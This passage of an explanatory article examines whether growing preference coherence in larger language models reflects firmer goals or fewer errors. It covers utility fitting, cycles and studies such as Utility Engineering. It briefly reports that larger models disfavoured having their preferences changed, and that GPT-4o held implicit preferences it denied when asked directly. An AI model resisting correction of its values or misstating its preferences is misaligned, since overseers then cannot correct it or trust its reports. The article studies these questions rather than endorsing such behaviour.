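# Does Growing Preference Coherence in Larger Language Models Reflect Goals or Competence?

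## What preference coherence is and how it is measured in language models

Preference coherence is the degree to which a chooser's decisions between outcomes fit one consistent ranking. Researchers measure it in large language models (the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) by asking them to choose between pairs of outcomes, and more capable models tend to answer more coherently. This may be because larger models develop firmer goals or values, or only because they make fewer mistakes when reading the options, comparing them and answering.

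In *Utility Engineering*, the best-known study of growing preference coherence in larger language models, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) took the trend as evidence that value systems emerge as models grow. Judging that claim requires knowing what the measurements capture. The measurements use a few ideas from decision theory and a statistical procedure that psychologists and economists first applied to people.

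### Preferences, cycles and utility functions

A preference relation describes how a chooser ranks pairs of outcomes. The outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues presented to their models include "You receive a horse", "You receive a kayak" and "You receive a cloud storage account with 10 terabytes of space". A chooser may prefer either the horse or the kayak, or be indifferent between them.

Preferences are complete if, for every pair of options, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Completeness rules out only cases where the chooser cannot rank the options at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be better or worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

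Preferences are transitive if a chooser who prefers the horse to the kayak, and the kayak to the storage account, also prefers the horse to the storage account. If the chooser instead prefers the storage account to the horse, the three preferences form a cycle.

A utility function assigns each outcome a number so that the preferred of any two outcomes has the higher number. For the transitive chooser, the horse, kayak and storage account could be assigned 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 7 and −4, because only the order matters. With a finite list of outcomes, a utility function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. The cycle has no utility function because the horse's number would have to be larger than itself.

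The usual argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is the money pump. Suppose a person with the cyclic preferences above owns the horse and will pay a dollar for any swap she prefers. A dealer sells her the storage account for the horse and a dollar, then the kayak for the storage account and a dollar, then the horse for the kayak and a dollar. She owns what she started with and is three dollars poorer. The book *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a known weakness of this argument, which is that a person who knows the whole series of offers in advance can stop after the first trade. The book then constructs other series of offers that exploit even a buyer who plans ahead.

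People sometimes have cyclic preferences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists lack of knowledge and lack of discrimination among the possible causes. For example, someone who can taste a difference of two lumps of sugar but not one may have cyclic preferences among three cups of coffee sweetened differently. A cycle in someone's choices can therefore come from their values or from a limited ability to tell the options apart.

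### From forced choices to fitted utilities

Language models rarely rank outcomes unprompted, so researchers infer a ranking from forced choices. Mazeika and colleagues presented a model with two outcomes, labeled Option A and Option B, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to respond with only "A" or "B".

A single answer is weak evidence of a preference because language models produce text partly at random. At each step, a model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors high-scoring tokens. Mazeika and colleagues set the temperature to 1.0 and, in most experiments, ran each prompt ten times. Researchers with access to a model's scores can get the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly, without repeating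 the prompt, as *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) does.

Researchers also have to swap the order of the options, because some models favour one letter regardless of which option it labels. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. They concluded that the model always answers "A" when it is indifferent and the prompt doesn't let it say so. Pooling the two orders counts these answers as a 50–50 split, and they found that fitted utilities then predicted the models' other choices much better. This supports their interpretation, but a bias towards one letter that appears only when the options are close in value would produce the same pattern.

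The following invented counts show what the procedure yields for the three outcomes, with ten answers in each order.

| Comparison | Chosen when listed as A | Chosen when listed as B | Pooled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse over kayak | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.90 |
| Kayak over storage | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.70 |
| Horse over storage | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.95 |

The next step turns these shares into one number per outcome. Choices that vary from one attempt to the next cannot match an ordinary utility function, which allows no variation, so researchers fit a random utility model instead. In such a model every outcome has a score plus random noise, and the outcome with the higher total wins. Mazeika and colleagues used the Thurstonian version, in which the noise follows a bell curve:

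P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²))

P(x over y) is the probability that the model chooses x over y. The fitted utilities μx and μy are the average scores of the two outcomes, and the variances σx² and σy² measure how widely each score scatters around its average. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of z, and Φ(0) is 0.5. The model chooses x whenever x's score minus y's score is above zero. The formula follows because the difference between two independent bell-curve scores also has a bell-curve distribution, with average μx − μy and variance σx² + σy².

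To work the example, let every variance be 0.5, which makes the denominator 1, and set the utility of the storage account to 0. The share of 0.70 for kayak over storage then requires a kayak utility of about 0.52, since Φ(0.52) is about 0.70. The share of 0.90 for horse over kayak requires a gap of about 1.28, which puts the horse at 1.80:

P(horse over kayak) = Φ((1.80 − 0.52)/√(0.5 + 0.5)) = Φ(1.28) ≈ 0.90

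Doubling that gap would raise the probability to about 0.995, but so would halving the noise (the denominator) and leaving the gap unchanged. Choice data alone therefore cannot distinguish a strong preference from one with little noise, so researchers fix the scale by convention. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, for instance, sets every σ to 1, which makes the denominator √2.

The Bradley–Terry model replaces the bell curve with the S-shaped logistic function, so that P(x over y) = 1/(1 + e^−(βx − βy)), where βx and βy are the scores of the two outcomes. Chess Elo ratings are based on the same formula. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) fitted this model to the choices of 20 language models and reported the results in Elo points, where a gap of 600 points means that the higher-rated option wins 97% of the time. They added a separate term for letter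 bias, which was large in several of the language models.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) proved that the rule a language model uses to draw its next token is mathematically identical to a logistic random utility model, with the token scores as utilities and the temperature as the size of the noise. But this result applies to the letters "A" and "B" within a single prompt. It does not guarantee that the kayak gets the same score against a horse as against a storage account, so Buchanan and Foster treat properties such as transitivity as hypotheses to test.

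Researchers test coherence by fitting the utilities to some of the comparisons and then predicting the rest. In the example, the first two rows of the table fixed all three utilities, and the third row was held out. The Thurstonian fit predicts that the horse beats the storage account with probability Φ(1.80), or 0.96, and the Bradley–Terry fit gives 0.95. The model chose the horse in 0.95 of the trials, so one ranking accounts for all three rows. If the model had chosen the storage account most of the time, the prediction would have failed.

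Mazeika and colleagues used 500 outcomes, which form 124,750 pairs. Asking about every pair would take a lot of compute, so their program starts with a random selection, fits initial utilities, and then picks further pairs whose utilities are close together and which it has compared least. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* likewise covers 500 items with 12,500 adaptive comparisons, about a tenth of the possible pairs. Accuracy on held-out pairs usually measures only whether the fitted utilities favour the same outcome as the model, regardless of whether the model chose it 55% or 100% of the time. Current models do well by this measure. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports fits for seven recent models on choices about religions, animals, countries and policies, with a mean held-out accuracy of 94.4% and no result below 88.9%.

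A second measure is how often a model's preferences form a cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. Researchers draw three outcomes at random and calculate the probability that the model's choices among them form a cycle. A model that answered by coin toss would produce one a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. The invented model in the table would produce one about 6% of the time if each pair got a single draw, even though the scores that fit it form a perfect ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) points out that every random utility model assumes that the underlying preferences are coherent and that apparent cycles come from noise. A good fit makes that assumption plausible but does not prove it.

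Completeness is harder to measure, because a forced choice compels an answer. Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a proxy, defined as the average distance of the pooled shares from 50–50. This measures how rarely a model is indifferent, but an indifferent chooser can have complete preferences. Buchanan and Foster use the word in a weaker sense, for the probability that the model answers with one of the permitted letters.

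A forced choice can conceal that a model is indifferent or that its preference depends on context. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead of choosing one. Depending on the model, these two answers made up between 48.2% and 100% of responses. "Depends" can be a sensible answer when the options are abstract values, and may be less often when they are concrete, such as a horse and a kayak. Still, a ranking fitted to forced choices may rank many options that the model would have left unranked if the prompt had allowed it.

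### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which are what people say they prefer, and revealed preferences, which are what their choices show. The two often diverge. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model endorses when asked general questions with the decisions it makes in detailed scenarios.

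Wang and colleagues consider that too loose. The scenarios in *Alignment Revisited* include runaway trolleys that nobody expects the model to divert, and in their view a choice reveals a preference only if the chooser has to live with the result. In their own experiments the models had to carry out whatever they picked: the shorter or longer version of a task such as alphabetical sorting, one of two questions from the website Quora, or one of two pieces of professional work. (To save money the researchers cut the professional work off after 300 tokens, but the models had no warning of this when they chose.)

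By that standard, the forced choices about horses and kayaks are stated preferences, because the model never receives what it chooses. Mazeika and colleagues also name stated preference as their primary method, but the appendices to their paper call the same measurements "revealed preferences". Buchanan and Foster apply that term to a one-letter answer about an imaginary investment portfolio. Readers who see the term therefore have to check whether the model's answer had any consequences.

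Neither kind of evidence requires a view on whether a language model has a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says a reply to the question "which do you prefer?" can be treated as an introspective report or as one more piece of behaviour. The fitting procedure only needs the reply to be treated as behaviour. Wang and colleagues explicitly define "preference" as a disposition to choose one thing over another, and leave consciousness and pleasure aside.

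### Base models, post-training and MMLU

Developers train a language model in stages. The first produces a base model, which has learned only to predict how a text continues. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant using example conversations, human or automated feedback, and rewards for good answers. A base model may continue a forced-choice prompt with more text of the same sort instead of answering it, so low coherence at this stage can reflect unfamiliarity with the format. Some studies include a base model for comparison, such as *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which uses the base version of GLM-4.5 as its baseline. Mazeika and colleagues list only chat models for most of their experiments. These models have all gone through post-training, so a trend across them cannot show which stage of training produced the coherence.

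"Scale" suggests the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, but developers of commercial systems often keep that number secret. Mazeika and colleagues therefore compared their models by their scores on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a test of knowledge across dozens of school, university and professional subjects that serves as a proxy for capability. Many newer models score close to the maximum, so Wang and colleagues replaced MMLU with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite rating on which their 20 models ranged from 12 to 57. MMLU is also an awkward yardstick for studying coherence because it is a multiple-choice test. A model that loses track of which letter belongs to which option will both score badly on MMLU and give erratic answers to preference questions.

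## The evidence that coherence rises with model size

Mazeika and colleagues found that models with higher MMLU scores made more coherent choices on almost every measure. They tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models on their 500 outcomes, ranging from Meta's Llama 2 series of 2023 to Llama 3.3 and xAI's Grok 2 in late 2024. An appendix lists 33 chat models, ten more than the main text, so some results may rest on more models than others. By default, they compared about 9,000 pairs of outcomes for each model and collected 20 answers per pair.

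Most trends are reported as correlations with MMLU score. A correlation of 1 or −1 means the models fall on a straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship. A "loss" in the table is a distance from the ideal, so a negative correlation means that models with higher MMLU scores tended to come closer to it.

| What the researchers measured | Correlation with MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the fitted utilities on held-out pairs | 0.756 |
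| Expected-utility loss, probabilities stated | −0.874 |
| Expected-utility loss, probabilities left implicit | −0.676 |
| Instrumentality loss, realistic probabilities | −0.556 |
| Instrumentality loss, unrealistic probabilities | 0.134 |
| Free-form answers that match the top-ranked outcome | 0.873 |
| Spread of utilities among models with similar scores | −0.976 |

### Decisiveness, cycles and fit

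Higher-scoring models were more decisive. On average, 90.3% of GPT-4o's answers about a pair went to the outcome it favoured. A simulated model that tossed a coin for every answer averaged 58.7% rather than 50%, because 20 tosses rarely split evenly.

Cycles became rarer as scores rose, and their probability dropped below 1% for the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues gave the logarithm of this probability as −1.61 for GPT-4o and −0.484 for the coin-tosser. If the base is 10, these are about 2.5% and 33%. These figures don't quite fit, because GPT-4o would then be above 1% and coin tosses should produce cycles 25% of the time. The difference between the two is still large.

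The fall in cycles is partly the rise in decisiveness over again. Suppose that a model has a perfect ranking of three outcomes, but picks the higher-ranked outcome of any pair only with probability p. Its answers form a cycle if it gets only the top-against-bottom pair wrong, or if it gets only that pair right:

P(cycle) = p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p)

The probability of a cycle is 25% when p is 0.5, 9% when p is 0.9, and just under 1% when p is 0.99. A model that became more decisive would therefore produce fewer cycles even if its ranking never changed, so the rise in decisiveness and the fall in cycles are not independent evidence.

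The accuracy of the fitted utilities on held-out pairs is a better test. It was 92.0% for GPT-4o and 50.3% for the coin-tosser. Accuracy rose with MMLU score, with a correlation of 0.756, so a linear fit to MMLU score accounts for only about 57% (0.756 squared) of the variation in accuracy between models.

Being more coherent than a coin toss is also a low bar. A program that always picked whichever outcome comes first alphabetically would be perfectly decisive, never produce a preference cycle and fit a utility function without error. The comparison with random answers rules out noise, but it doesn't show what property the model is ranking the outcomes by.

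### Looking for utilities inside the models

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Mazeika and colleagues fed single outcomes to three Llama models, with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and trained linear probes on the activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, with the weights chosen to predict some quantity. These probes predicted the average and variance of each outcome's fitted utility. The researchers then checked how well the predicted utilities accounted for each model's choices between pairs of outcomes.

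The probe did little better than chance in the smallest model, but in the largest it was nearly as accurate as utilities fitted directly to the choices. Its predictions also improved in deeper layers. The researchers took this as direct evidence that utility representations exist inside large models.

The probe uses the activations for only one outcome at a time, so the 70-billion-parameter model must already hold information that predicts its later choices before it processes the alternative. This is evidence against the idea that each answer depends only on the wording of a particular pair. But a probe can pick up information that the model never uses when it chooses. For example, the activations for "You receive a horse" presumably also encode whether most people would be pleased to get one. The weak result for the smallest model is also hard to interpret, because if its choices are close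 to random, there is little utility for a probe to find.

### Gambles and means to an end

A chooser who maximizes expected utility values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. If a model's fitted utilities for $100 and $0 are 2 and 0, then its utility for "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" should be 1. Meeting this condition requires more than a consistent ranking, because the gaps between the utilities have to be right as well as their order.

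Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to gambles the same way they did to ordinary outcomes, and measured the average distance between each gamble's utility and its expected value. The distance shrank as MMLU scores rose. They repeated the test with uncertain events whose probabilities the prompt did not give. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should be near the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by how likely each is to win. The distance again shrank as MMLU scores rose, but the trend was weaker. They concluded that larger models do more than plug stated probabilities into a formula.

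Another experiment tested whether models value some things as means to others. The researchers wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting states and two final states. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't, and then either gets promoted or burns out and leaves the company. He has a 70% chance of promotion if he works hard and a 20% chance if he doesn't. If promotion is worth 1 and burnout 0, someone who values effort only for its results should value working hard at 0.7 and not working hard at 0.2. For each scenario, the researchers found the values for the two final states that best fit the model's four utilities, and called the remaining error the instrumentality loss.

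This loss fell as MMLU score rose, though the correlation of −0.556 is the weakest of those the researchers count as evidence of emerging values. As a control, they replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones, so that working hard made promotion less likely. With these, the losses were much higher and the downward trend disappeared. The control shows that the models' utilities follow ordinary cause and effect, and that the procedure does not fit just any set of probabilities. It does not show planning, which the researchers suggest may be emerging. A model that had only absorbed the common opinion that hard work is good and burnout is bad could produce much the same four numbers.

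### Free-form answers and agreement between models

The experiments so far all used one-letter answers. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which one painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston the model would save from a fire. They compared each answer with the utilities they had fitted to the same options. The share of answers that named the top-ranked option rose with MMLU score and exceeded 60% for the largest models. For Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, the share was 36.6%.

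This is useful evidence because a habit tied to the letters "A" and "B" could not produce it. The ranking from the forced choices partly carries over to a different kind of question, though even the largest models often named something other than their top-ranked option. The choice between paintings was also hypothetical.

The utilities of different models also grew more alike. The researchers treated each model's 500 utilities as a vector and measured how closely each pair of vectors pointed in the same direction. Agreement was greatest among models with high MMLU scores, including models from different developers. The researchers also compared each model with the four closest to it in MMLU score, and the spread of utilities within these groups fell steeply as scores rose.

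The correlation for this spread, −0.976, is less impressive than it looks, because neighbouring groups share most of their members, which smooths out the differences between individual models. The agreement between large models from different companies is still striking, and the researchers suggested that overlapping training data causes it. Agreement would also rise somewhat if larger models were just less noisy, because two noisy versions of the same ranking resemble each other less than two clean ones.

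### What the rankings contain

Some of the preferences this method reveals also change with scale. To study patience, Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after one to sixty months. In larger models, the value of delayed money more closely followed a hyperbolic curve, which drops quickly over short delays and slowly over long ones. Human choices tend to have this shape too. The researchers excluded models whose answers gave no consistent curve, so the result applies only to those that were already fairly coherent on this task.

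Larger models also disliked outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, while their liking for other kinds of power stayed about the same as size increased. They were also less willing to have their preferences changed. To measure this, the researchers described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and found that larger models ranked the more drastic reversals lower. The researchers added that this does not mean present models actively resist such changes.

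The researchers also worked out implicit exchange rates by comparing different numbers of lives saved. They reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and noted that the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly. Most models' preferences on 150 US policy proposals clustered together on the political left.

These findings matter for the view that coherence reflects goals because they go beyond obvious comparisons. Almost anyone would rank $500,000 above $10, and a model could learn that ranking from a few pages of text. A ranking of lives by country is not obvious, and a developer would not want it. It is unlikely to result from better reading comprehension alone, although it could still come from patterns in the training text.

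The researchers also tried to change a model's ranking. They simulated a citizens' assembly by prompting a language model with profiles based on US census data, then trained Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce the assembly's choices. After two passes through 10,196 training questions, Llama agreed with the assembly's majority on 90.6% of new questions, up from 73.2%. This shows that a coherent ranking is not hard to alter, at least in a model of this size.

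### Robustness checks

A ranking that changed with the wording of the question would hardly count as a value system, so Mazeika and colleagues repeated their measurements on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with altered questions. They translated the questions from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish. They also rephrased them, changed capitals, punctuation and spacing, added typing errors, and replaced the labels "A" and "B" with others such as "Red" and "Blue" or "1" and "2". In each case the fitted utilities correlated strongly between versions, while randomly generated utilities did not. Changing the temperature made almost no difference, with correlations above 0.99. Changing the number of answers per pair had a larger effect on GPT-4o.

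They also placed the questions inside long records of software repair work to see whether unrelated technical text would change the utilities. They followed seven randomly chosen outcomes through ten stages of such a record, and the utilities barely changed.

These checks make it unlikely that the two models' rankings are artifacts of one prompt. They do not test the trend, because both models score well on MMLU: of the 21 models compared, GPT-4o had the highest score and GPT-4o mini the sixth highest. The checks therefore do not show whether the low coherence of small models would persist if the prompt were reworded, or whether some of them would do better with a prompt that suited them.

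The researchers also acknowledge a limitation in treating each outcome as a piece of news, because its value then depends on what the model already assumes about the world. A model that believes cancer has been cured may give little weight to the announcement of a cure. They report little distortion from this in practice, but it makes utilities from different models less comparable, which matters most for the finding that large models agree.

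### "Value systems emerge"

Mazeika and colleagues concluded from these results that "value systems emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense". One of their diagrams contrasts the older view of AI systems as passive tools with their own finding that "AIs are acquiring their own goals and values". An earlier version of the paper ended by suggesting that "genuine internal utilities" emerge, but the version presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 dropped "genuine". The Center for AI Safety, where several of the researchers work, claimed in *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval*, a newsletter issue for non-specialists, that models rank outcomes systematically and are "optimizing for internally learned values".

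The data show that large chat models have stable rankings over a wide range of outcomes, while those of small models are much less stable. The cause is harder to establish because the design compares finished models that differ in many ways. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, differ in size, in the amount and quality of their training data, and in their post-training. Any of these could account for the difference in coherence.

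The horizontal axis measures MMLU score, not model size. Llama 2 13B ranks below Qwen2.5 1.5B on it, despite having about nine times as many parameters. The correlations in the table also pool all the model families. The list of models includes seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and a trend within that family would come closer to isolating the effect of size.

The axis measures performance on a multiple-choice test, whose format resembles that of the preference questions. The correlation may therefore mean only that whatever helps a model choose the right letter in a chemistry question also helps it choose the same outcome when asked twice. When the options are gambles, a model that cannot weight outcomes by their probabilities will depart from expected utility whatever it prefers. This objection applies less to the free-form answers, but they too depend on understanding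 the question and remembering the options.

### GPT-3.5 and the budget experiments of 2023

Near-perfect consistency had appeared in a weaker model two years earlier. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, a standard exercise from experimental economics. In each task, the model divided 100 points between two goods at given prices. The goods were two risky assets, payments today and in a month, payments to itself and to a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers gave it 25 tasks for each pair, with different prices in each task, and repeated the whole set 100 times.

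Budget choices can contradict each other much as forced choices can. Suppose a shopper buys basket X when she could have afforded basket Y, and on another day buys Y although X would have cost less. If she always prefers more to less, no utility function explains both purchases. Economists measure the severity of such contradictions with the critical cost efficiency index. A score of 1 means there are no contradictions, and a score of 0.95 means they disappear if one ignores differences of up to 5% of the budget.

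GPT-3.5 Turbo's average consistency scores on the four kinds of goods were between 0.997 and 0.999, compared with 0.963 to 0.985 for people in a parallel experiment. Random choices would rarely pass the test, since 99.9% of simulated shoppers who chose at random contradicted themselves at least once. But a high score does not require much deliberation. A shopper who always spent 50 points on each good would score a perfect 1, although the model's choices responded to prices more strongly than that shopper's would.

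Two small changes to the task lowered the scores. When Chen and colleagues quoted prices as points per unit instead of units per point, which left every budget unchanged, the averages fell to between 0.698 and 0.901. When they had the model choose from 11 baskets instead of dividing the points freely, the averages fell to between 0.780 and 0.908. People also became less consistent, but by a smaller amount. The researchers speculated that in an unfamiliar format the model defaulted to phrases common in its training text, such as an equal split.

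Mazeika and colleagues ordered 21 models by MMLU score, and GPT-3.5 Turbo came tenth, in the middle of the range. Its choices were already more consistent than people's in one format, but not in another that offered the same options. Firm preferences over meat and tomatoes should not depend on how the prices are written. The coherence a study finds therefore depends on both the model and the format, and a small model's low score may reflect the format more than the model.

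### Measurements on newer models

Later studies have extended the comparison beyond the models of 2023 and 2024. The closest to a replication, by Wang and colleagues, covers 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the models chose which Quora questions to answer, cycles became rarer as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index rose, with a correlation of −0.67. Preference strength, measured as the average distance of the fitted probabilities from 50–50, increased with the index, with a correlation of 0.51 for the Quora questions and 0.55 for professional tasks.

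The researchers here also measured capability with a test score, MMLU, so they repeated their analysis with six other measures, including a test of graduate-level science, a ranking based on users' votes and the model's release date. Of their 15 correlations between behaviour and capability, 14 kept the same sign with all six. The trend therefore does not depend on using MMLU or on studying choices without consequences. However, all these measures rise together, and none separates capability from the training that newer models receive.

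Letter bias accounts for some of the trend. Wang and colleagues calculated cycles from the models' raw choices. They randomized the order of the options but did not average out its effect, so a strong bias towards one position will produce cycles by itself. On the professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B's odds of picking the first of two equally attractive options were 257 to 1. When the researchers excluded the models with strong biases, the correlation weakened to −0.60 for Quora questions and to −0.25 for professional tasks. The professional-task result, based on the remaining 13 models, is indistinguishable from no trend.

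They regard the results for all 20 models as more representative, because incoherent choices are incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for describing behaviour but less helpful for explaining the trend. A model that picks the first option regardless of its content has failed to compare the options, so its choices don't show how firm its preferences are.

On several other measures, a small recent model can look about as coherent as a large one when the comparisons are simple. Buchanan and Foster found that the share of transitive triples in choices between investments was 0.957 for Qwen 3 8B and 1.000 for both Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's frontier models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities predicted 93.6% of Qwen3.5-9B's held-out choices, close to the average for all seven models. *Incoherent Values?* reports a case within the GPT-5.4 family in which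 the larger model is less coherent than a smaller one.

A wide gap between large and small models remains on a harder task. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tests how models choose between a short-term and a long-term option, given a time horizon. It scores them on horizons of one to five years, where the short-term option is the rational one. Large commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose it 95–100% of the time, while most open-weight models with about 4 billion parameters or fewer did so less than half the time. Anthropic's Claude models got their perfect scores by following a simple rule of taking the short-term option whenever the horizon was under ten years. At longer horizons, where the rule no longer applied, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 began to choose according to the order of the options,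 while Claude Opus 4.7 remained stable.

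## Two explanations of the trend, firmer goals and fewer errors

Preferences may become more coherent in larger language models because the models have firmer goals or because they make fewer errors when comparing options. The choices look the same either way. Similarly, a shopper who wavered between two coats last year may choose at once today because she now knows what she likes, or because she can read the labels with her new glasses. A further complication with language models is that they learn from text full of other people's preferences.

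### What each reading claims

On the goal reading, larger models have a ranking of outcomes that helps to cause their choices. This ranking becomes firmer as capability grows, so larger models develop preferences between outcomes that a small model treats as much the same. Mazeika and colleagues hold this view. They ask whether language models are "merely parroting opinions" or have value systems that shape their decisions, and they take the free-form answers as a sign that larger models increasingly use their utilities to decide. They add that such value systems could lead to goal-directed behaviour, which is a larger claim. Goal-directedness is the tendency to use one's abilities to bring about particular outcomes, and a model could rank outcomes without trying to bring any of them about.

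According to the competence explanation, coherence rises because larger models make fewer errors when they read the options, compare them and answer. This could happen in two ways, which have different implications for goals.

Models of every size may have much the same ranking, with small models making more errors in reporting it. A small model would then prefer the horse to the kayak, as a large one does, but would more often misread an option or lose track of which letter labels it. If so, the trend is not evidence that goals become firmer with size, though the ranking might still be a goal in models of every size.

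The other possibility is that the model has no ranking of its own. When asked which state of the world it would prefer, it judges which one is better, much as it would judge which of two rivers is longer. If so, larger models are more coherent because they judge more accurately. Their answers are consistent because the question has a fairly stable answer, and the model need not have goals.

Models can produce a ranking that they do not hold in any lasting sense. To map political opinions, Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to each role. The utilities for the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. Two separately fitted rankings can correlate at 0.98 only if both contain little noise, so a single model produced several steady rankings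 on request. The model may still lastingly hold the ranking it gives when nobody assigns a role, but the steadiness of that ranking is not enough to show this.

The goal and competence explanations can both be partly right. Larger models could have firmer preferences and also report them with fewer errors, in which case the disagreement is about how much of the trend each change explains.

### Imitation of the training text

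A third explanation is that larger models more closely imitate values that are common in their training text or that developers set in post-training. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that shared training text explains why the utilities of large models converge. They still consider these utilities more than a bias in the data, because a utility function has far more structure than a bias and gives a model something to maximize.

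Imitation explains where a model's ranking comes from, not what the ranking does. People absorb most of their values from those around them and hold them no less firmly because of it. The goal reading is right about a model if its imitated ranking steers what it does, and the judgment version is right if the model uses the ranking only to answer questions about what is better. Imitation fits less well with a ranking that stays fixed as models grow, since closer imitation should change the order of the outcomes as well as the clarity of the answers.

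Nor does better imitation always mean more coherence. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* points out that models learn from millions of authors with incompatible values, and that the annotators whose feedback guides post-training may disagree too. It likens a model to a parliament whose members combine to produce each answer. Suppose that the training text has three authors, each with a perfectly consistent ranking:

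- Author 1: horse, kayak, storage account
- Author 2: kayak, storage account, horse
- Author 3: storage account, horse, kayak

Two of the three authors prefer the horse to the kayak, two prefer the kayak to the storage account, and two prefer the storage account to the horse. This is Condorcet's voting paradox. A model that always sided with the majority would produce a cycle every time. A model that picked an author at random for each question would produce one with probability (2/3)³ + (1/3)³, or 1/3, compared with 1/4 for a model that answered by coin toss.

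A model that perfectly imitates a group of people who disagree can therefore be less coherent than one that answers at random. *Incoherent Values?* similarly suggests that some inconsistency in models reproduces contradictions in the training text. Imitation produces coherence only where most writers of that text agree, or where post-training has taught the model to express one consistent set of preferences.

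### Why choice data cannot separate goals from competence

As the previous section showed, a model with a fixed ranking produces fewer cycles as it answers more reliably. If its error rate is e, the probability of a cycle is e(1 − e). The sharp fall in cycles among large models could therefore happen without any change in what they prefer or how strongly.

The calculation assumes that errors are equally likely for every pair. A random utility model allows a more realistic comparison of the two explanations because it makes errors more common when two outcomes have similar utilities. For three outcomes with evenly spaced utilities, firmer preferences correspond to wider gaps between the utilities in the Thurstonian formula, and fewer errors correspond to a smaller σ.

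| | Gap between neighbours | σ | Higher neighbour chosen | Top chosen over bottom | Probability of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 9.8% |
| Every gap doubled | 2 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.998 | 0.8% |
| All noise halved | 1 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.998 | 0.8% |

The last two rows agree exactly. The equivalence already noted for a single pair holds for all pairs at once, and for any factor c:

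Φ((cμx − cμy)/√(σx² + σy²)) = Φ((μx − μy)/√((σx/c)² + (σy/c)²))

Decisiveness, the frequency of cycles and the accuracy of predictions on held-out pairs all come from these probabilities. If firmer goals and fewer errors affect all the pairs evenly, researchers cannot use any of these measures to tell the two explanations apart, however many outcomes or repetitions they add.

The same ambiguity affects the pairs on which a model has no clear preference. Larger models less often choose the same letter when the order of the two options is swapped, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as less indifference. But larger models may have formed new preferences between the options, or they may only be better at telling the options apart.

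The equivalence holds only for changes that stretch all the gaps in the same proportion. If larger models also reorder the outcomes, or come to dislike one kind of outcome more than others, the change will appear in their choices, and less noise cannot be the whole explanation.

### Coherence without goals, and goals without coherence

The purest example of the judgment version is a program that takes the names of two cities, looks up their populations and prints the name of the larger one. Its answers are complete and transitive, and population is a utility function that fits them perfectly. If its table of populations were full of errors and a programmer corrected them, its answers would become more coherent. The program would reproduce most of the basic trends in language models without having the goal of making any city grow.

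The measures of coherence use only the program's answers, so it doesn't matter to the scores that nobody asks the program what it prefers. If the question changed from "Which city is larger?" to "Which city do you prefer?" and the program answered as before, every score would stay the same.

A rule that always picks the longer of two options is as coherent as the alphabetical rule in the previous section, as long as no two options are the same length. Such rules are a problem for the competence reading as well, because they score high on coherence but require no understanding of the text. The length rule would pass some of the checks by Mazeika and colleagues, because the longer option stays longer when the labels change or the question is rephrased, and usually when the text is translated. It would fail on the gambles. "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" is longer than "$100", so the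 rule would rank the gamble above the sure sum, and the gamble's utility could not be the average of the utilities of $100 and $0.

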